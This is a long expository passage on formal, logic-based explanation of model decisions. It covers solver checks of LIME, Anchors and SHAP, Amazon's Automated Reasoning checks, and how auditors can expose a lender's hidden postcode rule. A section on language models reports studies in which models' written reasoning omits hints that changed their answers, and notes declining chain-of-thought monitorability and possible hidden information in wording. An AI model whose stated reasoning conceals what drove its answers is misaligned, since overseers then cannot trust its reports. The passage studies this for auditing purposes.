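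This doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to predict decisions. If *income* and *no_debt* guarantee a loan, they do so whether the lender uses a neuron or a table. An auditor who wants to know how the model works needs more, partly because models change. If the lender raises the neuron's threshold from 3 to 4, only applicants with all three facts in their favor still get a loan, but the table has no threshold to raise. Two networks that agree on every input today may also give different outputs after the same further training. And one network might infer an applicant's sex from other fields as an intermediate step, while another computes the same function without doing so. Telling them apart requires examining their internal values.

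Another common test requires similar explanations for similar inputs that get similar decisions. Sufficient reasons can fail it even on a single input, because testing the features in a different order can produce a different reason. Both reasons are true, so an explanation can fail this test without being false.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, which they call a "unicorn". They argue that an explanation approximates the model and loses information, so the two must differ on some inputs. They recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness and consider it unproductive to keep refuting methods with single counterexamples. Their argument about lost information is sound for surrogates, which imitate the model on every input. A sufficient reason is a claim about only those inputs that share certain values, and it can be entirely true of them,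 but it may cover very few inputs. The income and debts cited in the lender's letter, for example, determine the decision for only two of the eight possible applicants.

### Checking popular explainers with a solver

Anchors finds features by sampling and presents them as a rule that supposedly determines the decision. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example from a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset also fits the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

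The rule sounds reasonable, but it relies on hair and teeth, which are not among the seven features the model uses. A sufficient reason for the same decision is that the animal has a backbone and a tail, has no feathers, fins or legs, and does not produce milk.

Ignatiev and colleagues repeated this check on a larger scale. They trained boosted trees on five datasets about people, ran LIME and Anchors on every distinct input, and used an SMT solver to search the whole feature space for counterexamples. LIME only scores features, so for each input they took the same number of top-scoring features as a true sufficient reason contained. The table shows how often the chosen features failed to guarantee the decision.

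| Dataset | What the model predicts | LIME fails | Anchors fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending | A loan that turns out bad | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism | Reoffending after prison | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending by defendants | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German | Bad credit risk | 85.3% | 99.7% |

Anchors did well on the lending data, where true sufficient reasons are very short, averaging 1.4 features. On the German credit data, true sufficient reasons average nine features, but the rules from Anchors average 2.2. This range of results is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, a measure of how far a method can be trusted on a particular model and task. The check is also fast, averaging between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds per explanation.

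These models were all boosted trees, but Anchors also did badly on the neural networks that Bassan and colleagues tested, even though the features it selected only had to be sufficient within a small neighborhood.

### What Anchors promises

Anchors was never meant to give a guarantee for every input. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early description of the method, defines a rule's precision as the expected share of the inputs satisfying it that get the same class, under a chosen distribution. *MAnchors* (2025) restates the requirement as reaching a chosen precision with high probability. A rule with 95% precision may therefore have exceptions, and the solver's counterexample may be a combination of features that no real person has. On this reading, the 99.7% in the table means that almost every rule has at least one exception, not that the rules usually fail.

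This is a fair defense against the solver, but Anchors can also fall short of its own precision target. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) ran it on images of handwritten 3s and 5s with a required precision of 95%. For each rule, the paper then used a statistical model of the digits to generate 10,000 new images that fitted the rule. The share that received the same classification as the original image was often far below 95%. Part of the gap may arise because Anchors estimates precision from its own altered versions of the input rather than from this model. An auditor can't interpret a rule's precision without knowing which inputs it averages over.

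Logic can measure a rule's precision as well as find exceptions to it. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues translate the model and a rule from Anchors into one formula. Model counting finds how many assignments satisfy a formula, so it can show whether the rule has one exception or a million.

### A score of zero for the feature that matters

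The dispute about SHAP, which gave a score of 0 to the feature that determined a small tree's output, is harder to settle. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a function with two features, each 0 or 1, and a numerical output.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1,1), with output 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output whatever x₂ is, so {x₁} is the only sufficient reason and x₂ is irrelevant. SHAP starts from 0.75, the average of all four outputs, then fixes the features one at a time and records how the average changes.

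1. If x₁ comes first, the average rises from 0.75 to 1, a change of +0.25. Fixing x₂ then changes nothing.
2. If x₂ comes first, the average rises from 0.75 to 1.25, a change of +0.5. Fixing x₁ then brings it down to 1, a change of −0.25.
3. Each feature's score is its average change over the two orders. For x₁ this is (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0, and for x₂ it is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

The irrelevant feature thus outranks the only relevant one, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, if the outputs in the top row are −599 and 201, x₂ scores 100 and x₁ still scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous functions with the same defect, so it doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

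*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports exact feature-attribution scores for all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and return yes or no. In 61.7% of these functions, an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. Across all decisions (one per input for each function), this misranking occurs in at most one in ten, and an irrelevant feature ranks first in only 0.16%.

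The most frequent complaint, which applies to 99.7% of the functions, is that SHAP gives some irrelevant feature a nonzero score. SHAP's defenders have a good answer to this. In one of Marques-Silva's own examples, the function returns 1 if any of four features is 1, and the input is (0,0,0,1). Only the fourth feature is relevant. SHAP gives it a score of 0.23 and the others −0.06 each. The negative scores correctly reflect that a 0 in any of the first three places makes an output of 1 less likely on average.

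The same answer applies to the function with two features. Someone who didn't yet know x₁ would learn a good deal about the output from x₂, and SHAP counts that information. The underlying axiom from game theory gives a score of 0 to any feature with no influence. People often read a score of 0 as proof that a feature has no influence, which does not follow from the axiom. SHAP correctly measures average influence, but it is the wrong tool for finding out what a particular decision depended on, which is what an applicant or an auditor usually wants to know.

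Létoffé and colleagues quote a weaker defense of SHAP, that it is widely used and has more than 34,000 citations. They reply that popularity cannot show that a method is rigorous.

### Repaired scores

SHAP uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing out credit among players, to divide up a model's average output. Marques-Silva objects to the use of the average output, and SHAP's critics do not reject Shapley values themselves. A first repair replaced the average output with the probability that the decision stays the same. This removes the distortion caused by large numbers but makes no real difference for yes-or-no classifiers, whose outputs are already 0 or 1.

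The second repair gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. If features are added to the set one at a time, a feature's score is the share of all possible orders in which adding it makes the set sufficient. In the example above, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In general, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

Researchers have also measured voting power this way since the 1950s. The loan neuron works like a committee in which *income* has two votes, *no_debt* and *guarantor* have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. *Income* completes a sufficient set in four of the six orders and each of the others does so in one, so the scores for the approved applicant are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The scores stay the same if the lender lowers the threshold to 2, so they do not distinguish the two rules, and neither does the weighted version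 of formal feature attribution.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) introduced nuSHAP, a program that estimates the repaired scores. This takes far too many sufficiency tests to run with a verifier on a complex network, so nuSHAP tests sufficiency only on a sample, such as the training data. A set of features passes if every input in the sample that matches the explained input on those features also has the same class.

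Checking a sufficient reason only against a sample gives up most of what makes it valuable. In an example from Marques-Silva's talk, the sample contains seven inputs, each with four yes-or-no features, and the input to explain is (1,1,1,1). Features 2 and 4 count as a sufficient reason because no other input in the sample has a 1 in both places. The model might well give a different class to (0,1,0,1), which has both 1s but isn't in the sample.

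Létoffé and colleagues compared how nuSHAP and SHAP rank features on 11 datasets, using a 0-to-1 measure of overlap that focuses on the top five features. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, 0.37 for a model of the Adult data, and 0.00 for a network that classifies handwritten digits, the only neural network in the comparison. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is true of some of these models but not of the iris tree.

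Low overlap also doesn't show which program is wrong. The repaired scores of all features add up to 1, so if the digit images had the usual 784 pixels, the average score would be about 0.0013, which is less than the error of 0.0015 that the settings allowed. Unless a few pixels account for most of the total, much of nuSHAP's own ranking could be noise. nuSHAP is faster on the digits, taking 49 seconds per image against 281, but Marques-Silva still describes it as a prototype.

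### What people do with explanations

Researchers seem not to have published any experiment that measured what people understood or did after receiving logical explanations of a neural network's decisions. For contrastive explanations, researchers usually cite evidence that people ask for contrasts and like short answers. These preferences don't show that a contrast computed by a program helps people act correctly.

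More is known about heuristic explanations, and much of it is discouraging. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) cites earlier findings that explanations can help human auditors work faster, but also that simply having an explanation makes some users trust a model more, including when the explanation is wrong. Even data scientists who build models tend to rely too heavily on explanation tools.

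*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most offered shallow explanations that did little to help users understand the model. The most helpful kind, which let users interact with the system and adapt it, was also the most neglected. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the field should have experts verify outputs instead of trying to build trust by explaining black boxes after the fact. They are criticizing surrogates and importance scores, so their argument doesn't directly apply to proofs about the model itself. But a proof can also create too much trust, for example if a reader takes a guarantee about a decision as evidence that the decision was right.

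Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test called forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's decision. It would be worth adapting this test to sufficient reasons by giving people new inputs and recording two kinds of mistake. After reading the lender's letter, people should predict approval for anyone with sufficient income and no debts, and the first mistake would be not predicting it. The second would be predicting refusal for anyone with debts, which is wrong for applicants who have a guarantor. If many people made the second mistake, the explanation would be misleading them about the model even though it is true.

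### Does a true explanation of 300 pixels inform anybody?

An explanation that lists 300 pixel values probably doesn't help a person who simply reads it. Nobody can keep that many values in mind, and hardly any other image will share them all, so the explanation is useless for predicting the next decision. Displaying the pixels as an image helps only if they form a recognizable shape, and the pixels in the digit images did not.

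The objection is much weaker for forms. In the test by Ignatiev and colleagues, true sufficient reasons averaged between 1.4 and 9 features, few enough for a caseworker to read. The rules from Anchors were shorter, but on four of the five datasets at least 80% of them did not guarantee the decision.

Even with images, the pixels that the explanation leaves out can be informative. Suppose an auditor suspects that a network diagnoses patients from the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. If none of the explanation's 300 pixels lie on the label, changing only the label cannot alter this diagnosis within the domain of the guarantee. If some do, the auditor still can't tell whether changing the label could alter the diagnosis, because another sufficient reason might avoid the label.

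The auditor can settle it by using the verifier to check whether the diagnosis can change when only the label's pixels vary. If the verifier finishes, it either proves that the diagnosis cannot change or produces an altered X-ray that gets a different diagnosis. A person can easily understand either result without reading a list of pixels. This use of logic also comes closer to the interactive kind of explanation that Hoffman found most helpful, but the auditor has to suspect the label first.

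## Language-model rationales checked by a logic engine

A verifier can answer a question like the one about the X-ray label only if it finishes running. It would not finish on a large language model, since exact methods already ran out of time or memory on a small ResNet.

Language models are hard to explain with logic partly because of their size, but also because they return text. A classifier returns one of a few classes, so it is clear when its decision has stayed the same. For a language model, somebody has to specify which other texts would count as the same answer. Letting most of the words in a prompt vary freely also produces mostly gibberish. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. They consider even LIME-style scoring too computationally demanding for models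 of this size.

A language model can write a reason for its answer, and a program can check that reason. Researchers and companies translate the reason, or the rule it relies on, into formulas and give them to a solver or a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. This checks the text but doesn't show whether the text describes what happened inside the network.

### What written reasoning leaves out

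Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers commonly test these steps by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint toward a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert chose B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

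In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the right answer. These cues regularly changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning gave other reasons and omitted the cue. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of reasoning that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long chain can still leave out what changed the answer.

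Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. In 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, and customers often see only the final answer. The exact rates are uncertain because three automatic scoring methods, applied to the same cases, gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

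The test also cannot show that a model's chain of thought is faithful. A chain that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful, but one that mentions the hint may still omit other influences that nobody planted.

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what the leading developers had disclosed about the strongest models by October. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that its written reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehavior. The model can also complete many more tasks with no written reasoning at all. When a model can do this, any reasoning it does write need not include the steps that solved the task. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning in its latest models, though less of it in the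 more powerful ones.

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test. The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards, which planted hints can reveal. It may need the extra computation that writing more words provides, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer gets worse. The exact wording may also carry hidden information, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning makes the model do worse. No leading developer publishes results for a full set of these tests.

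Results are better for explanations that name a change to the input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit an input so that their own prediction changes, then runs the edited input to see whether it does. This check takes little compute and works for any contrastive explanation. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, a trend that must level off before it reaches 100%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a version of forward simulation with language models in place of people. These models predict another model's answers to altered questions with and without its explanation, and the gain in accuracy measures how informative the explanation was.

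Training can also make explanations more faithful. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two models with 8 billion weights for mentioning an inserted word exactly when it changed their decision. In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer from being helpful to taking credit, the explanation should mention that word. The correlation between a word's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. But training on random words carried over only slightly to phrases expressing a user's opinion, and only in one of the two models. An auditor therefore could not assume that a model trained this way discloses kinds of influence that its training left out.

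### From a document to a verdict

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks to businesses whose chatbots answer questions about refunds, benefits or loans. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how it works.

1. A language model reads the policy document in pieces and writes variables and rules. For a park that charges less in the low season, one rule is that if *isLowSeason* is true, *admissionFee* equals 0.75 times *baseFee*. Experts at the business can inspect and correct the resulting policy model, M.
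2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the exchange into premises P, the facts of the case, and a conclusion C, the answer. A solver compares the translations, so two formulas with the same meaning count as agreement even if they look different.
3. If all three agree, an SMT solver tests whether C follows from M and P.
4. The checker returns one of the verdicts below, along with evidence for it.

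| Verdict | What the solver established | Evidence returned |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P guarantee C | The rules that prove it |
| Invalid | M and P rule C out | The rules that C breaks |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave C open | One scenario where C is true and one where it is false |
| Impossible | P contradicts M | The rules in conflict |

If the translations disagree, the checker reports the ambiguity instead, with two competing readings and a scenario that separates them.

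The park example shows why a solver is useful here. Admission in the low season is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can pay part of the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar of value, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. The visit costs $35.75 without credits but $35.34 with 15 credits. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", whereas two Claude models that An and colleagues asked to judge the chatbot's answer accepted it.

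The published output also uses the final-fee variable inconsistently, leaving out the tax in one scenario and including it in the other. The verdict is still correct, but a solver can't detect this kind of slip because it doesn't interpret variable names.

### One policy, two valid proofs

Suppose a company's expense policy reads, "A claim is payable if it is approved and under $500, or an emergency." An employee submits a $300 emergency claim that nobody has approved. The sentence has at least two translations, where ↔ means "exactly when":

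Reading 1: payable ↔ (approved ∧ under_500) ∨ emergency

Reading 2: payable ↔ approved ∧ (under_500 ∨ emergency)

In the first reading, an emergency alone is enough, while in the second it only lifts the spending limit and every claim still needs approval. The comma favors the first reading, but a finance department could easily have meant the second.

To check whether the claim must be paid under reading 1, the solver adds the condition that the claim is not payable. Since *emergency* is true, the right-hand side of the formula is true, so *payable* must be true. This contradicts the added condition, which proves that the company must pay. Under reading 2, the solver adds the condition that the claim is payable. That requires *approved* to be true, but it is false, which proves that the company must refuse.

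Both proofs are correct, and an independent proof checker would accept them. The sufficient reasons are also sound, because the emergency guarantees payment under reading 1 and the missing approval guarantees refusal under reading 2.

Using ↔ is itself an interpretation, because the policy contains "if" and not "only if". With a one-way rule, reading 2 would leave unapproved claims undecided instead of proving a refusal, and the verdict would be "satisfiable". AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* recommends one-way rules for most purposes, so a business that uses the checker has to add the "only if" half deliberately.

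The solver certifies only the step from formula to verdict. AWS's documentation likewise warns that the translation into logic may contain errors and that the mathematics is reliable only if the translation is right. The verdict also covers only what the variables express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the checker may return "valid".

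A solver can help find an ambiguity if someone gives it both readings. When asked for a case on which they differ, it returns an unapproved emergency claim, the only kind on which they disagree. Someone in the finance department can then decide what the company meant without looking at a formula. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this idea to medical devices with a program, VERIMED, that translates the same requirement several times and treats disagreement between the translations as a sign of hidden ambiguity. This misses an ambiguity when every translation makes the same choice, perhaps because of a comma.

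Amazon's checker would probably miss the problem in the expense policy. It translates the chatbot's answer three times independently, but all three translations use the variables and rules of a single policy model. They could agree fully on what the employee asked even if the policy model contained the wrong reading of the policy. The business would have to find the mistake when it reviews the policy model, a step that An and colleagues describe as optional.

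*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests the rules themselves by requiring every relevant sentence of a policy to have a rule and every rule to have a sentence that justifies it. To check the second requirement, its program reconstructs each rule's meaning in English without access to the original sentence. This should expose rules that the policy does not support, but it is less likely to help with the expense policy, since the sentence there supports either reading.

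### How often the translation goes wrong

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that a chatbot's answers follow the business's rules. An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" in a test that used policy models nobody had reviewed and 563 questions and answers about policy documents, each run three times.

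That percentage means that wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all 1,689 decisions, so a program that approved nothing would score 100%. The checker approved only 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. The table compares the checker with other methods in the same test.

| Method | Answers approved | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
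| Amazon's checker, three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's checker, one translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges agree, no solver | 396 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| LINC, an earlier system with a theorem prover | 76 | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% |

Most of the checker's advantage over plain language-model judges comes from approving fewer answers. If the judges had approved only 179 answers with the same error rate, about 14 of those approvals would have been wrong, compared with the checker's 10. Unlike the judges, the solver also provides a list of rules or a counterexample that a person can examine. An and colleagues defend approving fewer answers, arguing that a business can send an unapproved answer back for revision or to a member of staff, and that a wrong approval does more harm.

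The solver's step is sound, so the 10 wrong approvals must come from translating the policy or the answer, or from mistakes in the test's labels. Label mistakes do occur in existing datasets, and the program for checking written reasoning in *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) can help find them. Other translation failures are visible. LINC could not produce a usable formula in 696 of the 1,689 runs, another system, Logic-LM, failed in 1,149, and Amazon's checker failed in five.

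For Ryanair's refund policy, human review reduced wrong approvals from 2 out of 13 to 0 out of 20 and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. The samples were small, and only about a third of the test cases were new to the reviewers. The review took several person-hours and raised questions that no program could have answered. For example, the policy offers a refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it.

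Translation is easier to check when the policy already exists in a formal language and people need it in English, because the English can be compared with the policy the system enforces. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, study the rules that determine who may use what in a cloud system. They found that language models explain these rules fluently but too imprecisely to rely on. Their tool represents the permitted requests as a finite automaton and has a language model simplify the description. It then uses model counting to measure how closely the simpler version matches the original, and falls back on the formal description if the match is too poor. In a user study, accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39% to 93%.

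### Explanations rewritten until they prove

Researchers have also used theorem provers to check everyday arguments, including in natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2025) translates statements into formulas and uses an SMT solver to detect fallacies. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed fallacies and false alarms, is 78% on one dataset and 80% on another. That is accurate enough to help sort arguments, but not to treat a single result as proof about the original text.

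*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) extends a 2025 system by Quan and colleagues that checks explanations as well as conclusions. In one case, a severely confused patient with a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The hypothesis is that one ought to treat the patient. The explanation is that a refusal made without mental competence does not express an autonomous decision, so the reason to treat remains. A language model translates the case, hypothesis and explanation into formulas, and the proof assistant Isabelle tries to derive the hypothesis. If the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

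The best combination, GPT-4o with a logic called KD, produced a provable explanation in 80 of 103 cases. The choice of logic made a large difference. KD and related logics did better on ethical cases, and first-order logic did better on commonsense ones. In ordinary first-order logic, "you are permitted to submit the assignment" does not follow from "you are obliged to submit it" unless someone adds a rule for this, but KD has the rule built in. Whether an argument counts as valid can therefore depend on which logic the checker's builder chose.

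Revising an explanation until it passes also limits what the result shows. Any hypothesis follows from any premise once the explanation includes the sentence "if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis". The program rejects explanations that contradict the premises, but it cannot reject one that is merely false. The 80 successes show that the system found explanations from which the hypotheses follow, not that those explanations are true or that the language model's first explanation was any good. The same caution applies to Amazon's checker. When a language model used the checker's feedback to revise rejected answers, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. The revised answers may well be better, but they don't show why the chatbot gave the original ones.

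### Correct labels beside the wrong prose

A checked claim can also make unchecked text next to it seem more credible. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to describe computer programs with both a prose explanation and structured labels for properties such as running time. A separate program supplied the correct labels. During training, the models also had to make those labels recoverable from their internal values while processing the explanation.

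This worked almost perfectly, since a simple classifier that read those internal values matched the correct labels 98.6% of the time, but the written explanations did not improve. Given selection sort, a method for putting a list in order, a model produced the correct labels, including a running time that grows with the square of the list's length. Its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", which describes a different algorithm with a different running time. In a controlled repeat, the explanations gave the correct running time in only about 18% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

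Inaccurate explanations were to be expected in this experiment, because the models were tiny by current standards and Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained them on explanations that did not match the programs. They also found, more generally, that training a model so that the correct label can be recovered from its internal values does not correct its text, however much weight that goal gets. Even when a program has verified the labels, an auditor therefore cannot assume that the text is correct.

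### When the solver decides and when it only approves

The solver can also make the decision itself. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that reviews documents for breaches of company policy, turns the policy into logical rules and uses true-or-false questions about the document to supply the facts. The rules then produce the verdict. In an expense system, a language model could similarly read each claim to set *approved*, *under_500* and *emergency*, and a solver could decide whether to pay. The proof would then cause the decision as well as justify it. Anything else in the claim, such as the employee's name, could affect the outcome only by changing one of those three values.

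Decisions can still be biased. If the language model recognizes emergencies more readily in some people's claims than in others', some decisions will be wrong even though every one has a valid proof. The same can happen when a network learns the wrong meanings for its symbols.

Amazon's checker, by contrast, runs after the chatbot has written its answer. AWS specifies that the checker only reports findings, and the business's own software determines what to do with them. "Valid" means that the policy supports the answer, but the chatbot may have reached that answer by applying the policy, following a hint in the question or guessing.

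This kind of justification is enough for some audits. An expense auditor, for example, wants to know whether each payment was due. If the policy settles every case and the translation is right, paying one claim and refusing another with the same facts can't both be valid, so a hidden motive can't change any answer that passes. Herrewijnen and colleagues make a related argument that a model's explanations should be treated as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as accounts of how the model reasoned. Auditors already check human officials' decisions against the rules, even though the officials can't prove what motivated them either.

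The case against relying on solver-checked rationales is strongest where the rules leave a choice. Suppose the policy adds that the company *may* pay approved claims over $500. Paying and refusing are then both consistent with the policy, so the solver returns "satisfiable" for either. A language model could favor one department over another and give a plausible reason every time. To detect this, an auditor has to know what drove the decisions, or at least compare many of them, because the bias would not show in the justifications.

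A justification for one answer is also weak evidence about the next. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a program that predicts a decision, paired with a second that narrates the prediction persuasively, would pass many of the tests that people take as evidence of explanation. Wang writes about models that explain human choices, but the argument applies equally well to a model that explains its own. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which limits how far their proposal can replace a test of faithfulness.

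Recording reasons before a decision is made can make it harder to fit them to the decision afterwards. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied language models that judge which of two summaries is better. Labels unrelated to the quality of the text affected the judges' rankings and explanations. The effect shrank markedly when judges first had to write notes with quotations from the source, could not edit them afterwards, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone. An expense system could likewise record the three values before any person or program proposes a decision. The model that reads the claims should preferably not see the policy, because it could use the policy to work out which values lead to payment.

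## What an outside party can verify

Recording the facts of a case before making a decision makes tampering harder, but this helps an outsider only if someone independent can inspect the record. A decision is auditable if an outside party can check its stated rationale against the deployed system. For a logical explanation, this takes five checks.

| Check | What the outside party does | What can still go wrong |
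|---|---|---|
| The explained model is the deployed one | Compares the weights with a fingerprint that the owner published beforehand, and reruns recorded cases | The owner may use another model for cases that nobody reruns |
| The explanation is correct | Recomputes it, or runs a proof checker | The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds |
| The owner has stated the domain of the guarantee | Looks for real cases outside it | A filter for realistic inputs may exclude real people |
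| Somebody has validated the symbols | Compares them with labels that people gave to a sample of cases | The sample may miss the cases where a symbol is wrong |
| The owner did not choose the explanation to mislead | Asks for other explanations of the same decision | There may be too many to list |

An auditor can check a logic-based explanation by testing whether the stated set of features is sufficient, which takes one verifier call. This is better than rerunning the deletion algorithm, which may return a different sufficient reason even if the owner's is correct. A verifier can't check LIME's scores this way, because they don't describe a property that must hold for every input. The scores come from random samples, so an exact check means repeating the calculation with the same samples and settings.

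The auditor also has to decide what counts as the model. Suppose a lender has a separate model for each postcode and sends every application to the matching one. The postcode is not a feature of any of these models, so no explanation of them can include it, even if it determines who gets a loan. The audit therefore has to cover the step that selects the model. A narrow domain can have the same effect. If a guarantee covers only people in one postcode, the postcode never varies, so no sufficient reason includes it.

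### A true reason that hides the postcode

A second invented lender refuses anyone who has a low income or lives in a certain postcode.

| | Any other postcode | The blacklisted postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient income | approve | refuse |
| Low income | refuse | refuse |

An applicant with a low income who lives in the blacklisted postcode has two sufficient reasons for refusal, {*income*} and {*postcode*}. The lender writes to her, "We refused the loan because your income is too low." The letter can pass the first four checks, since a low income guarantees refusal at every address. But it omits that her address was also enough. If she finds a better-paid job and reapplies from the same address, the lender will refuse her again.

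The contrastive explanation reveals the postcode's role. Changing only the applicant's income or only her postcode still leads to a refusal, so the only contrastive explanation is {*income*, *postcode*}. She would learn from a letter based on it that she needed both a higher income and a different address.

Contrastive explanations can also hide the lender's use of postcode. Suppose the lender refuses only people who have a low income and live in the blacklisted postcode. The same applicant now has one sufficient reason, {*income*, *postcode*}, and two contrastive explanations, {*income*} and {*postcode*}. The lender can truthfully tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning the postcode.

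Demanding one explanation of each kind is also not enough. The first hypothetical lender could give its approved applicant the sufficient reason {*income*, *no_debt*} and the contrastive explanation {*income*}. Neither includes *guarantor*, even though that feature is relevant to the decision.

A complete list of either sufficient reasons or contrastive explanations would reveal every relevant feature, because the hitting-set duality means that any feature in one kind of explanation also appears in some explanation of the other kind.

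The second lender also can't hide its use of the postcode from everyone. For an applicant in the blacklisted postcode with a high enough income, the only sufficient reason is {*postcode*}, so the lender has to name it or lie. A consumer organization that collected enough letters would find such a case. Lies about sufficient reasons are easy to expose, because a single approved customer with a low income would disprove the claim that low income guarantees refusal.

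### What full disclosure costs

A complete list of sufficient reasons may be too long to compute or read, as it was for some decisions by automata. The owner could instead disclose all the contrastive explanations, which contain the same information and may be far fewer. But sometimes both lists are long, and an auditor also needs proof that the disclosed list is complete.

An auditor who is worried about one feature, such as postcode, can check whether any two possible applicants who differ only in that feature get different decisions. A verifier can look for such a pair by analyzing two copies of the network together.

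If a solver finds two inputs that differ only in postcode and get different decisions, the postcode alone is a contrastive explanation for both decisions. If it proves that no such pair exists, the postcode is not in any sufficient reason for any decision. If the postcode did belong to a sufficient reason, some input that matched the rest of the reason but had another postcode would get a different decision. Giving that input the original postcode would restore the original decision. Those two inputs would differ only in postcode, which contradicts the proof.

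For the second lender's model, the verifier would find an applicant with a sufficient income who gets the loan at one address but not at another. This shows that the model can depend on the postcode, but not that the postcode affected a particular refusal. The search would also miss a lender that replaced the postcode with something closely related, such as the customer's nearest branch.

ReasonX, the query tool by State and colleagues, can be used to query decision trees about partly described cases. In one example, a tree predicts whether water is liquid from the room temperature and the warmth added by a heater. If the user gives only a room temperature of −10 °C, ReasonX returns the condition under which the water is liquid, which is that the heater adds more than 10 and less than 110 degrees. An auditor could similarly specify a sufficient income, leave the address open, and see whether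 the decision depends on the address.

### How owners can manipulate explanations

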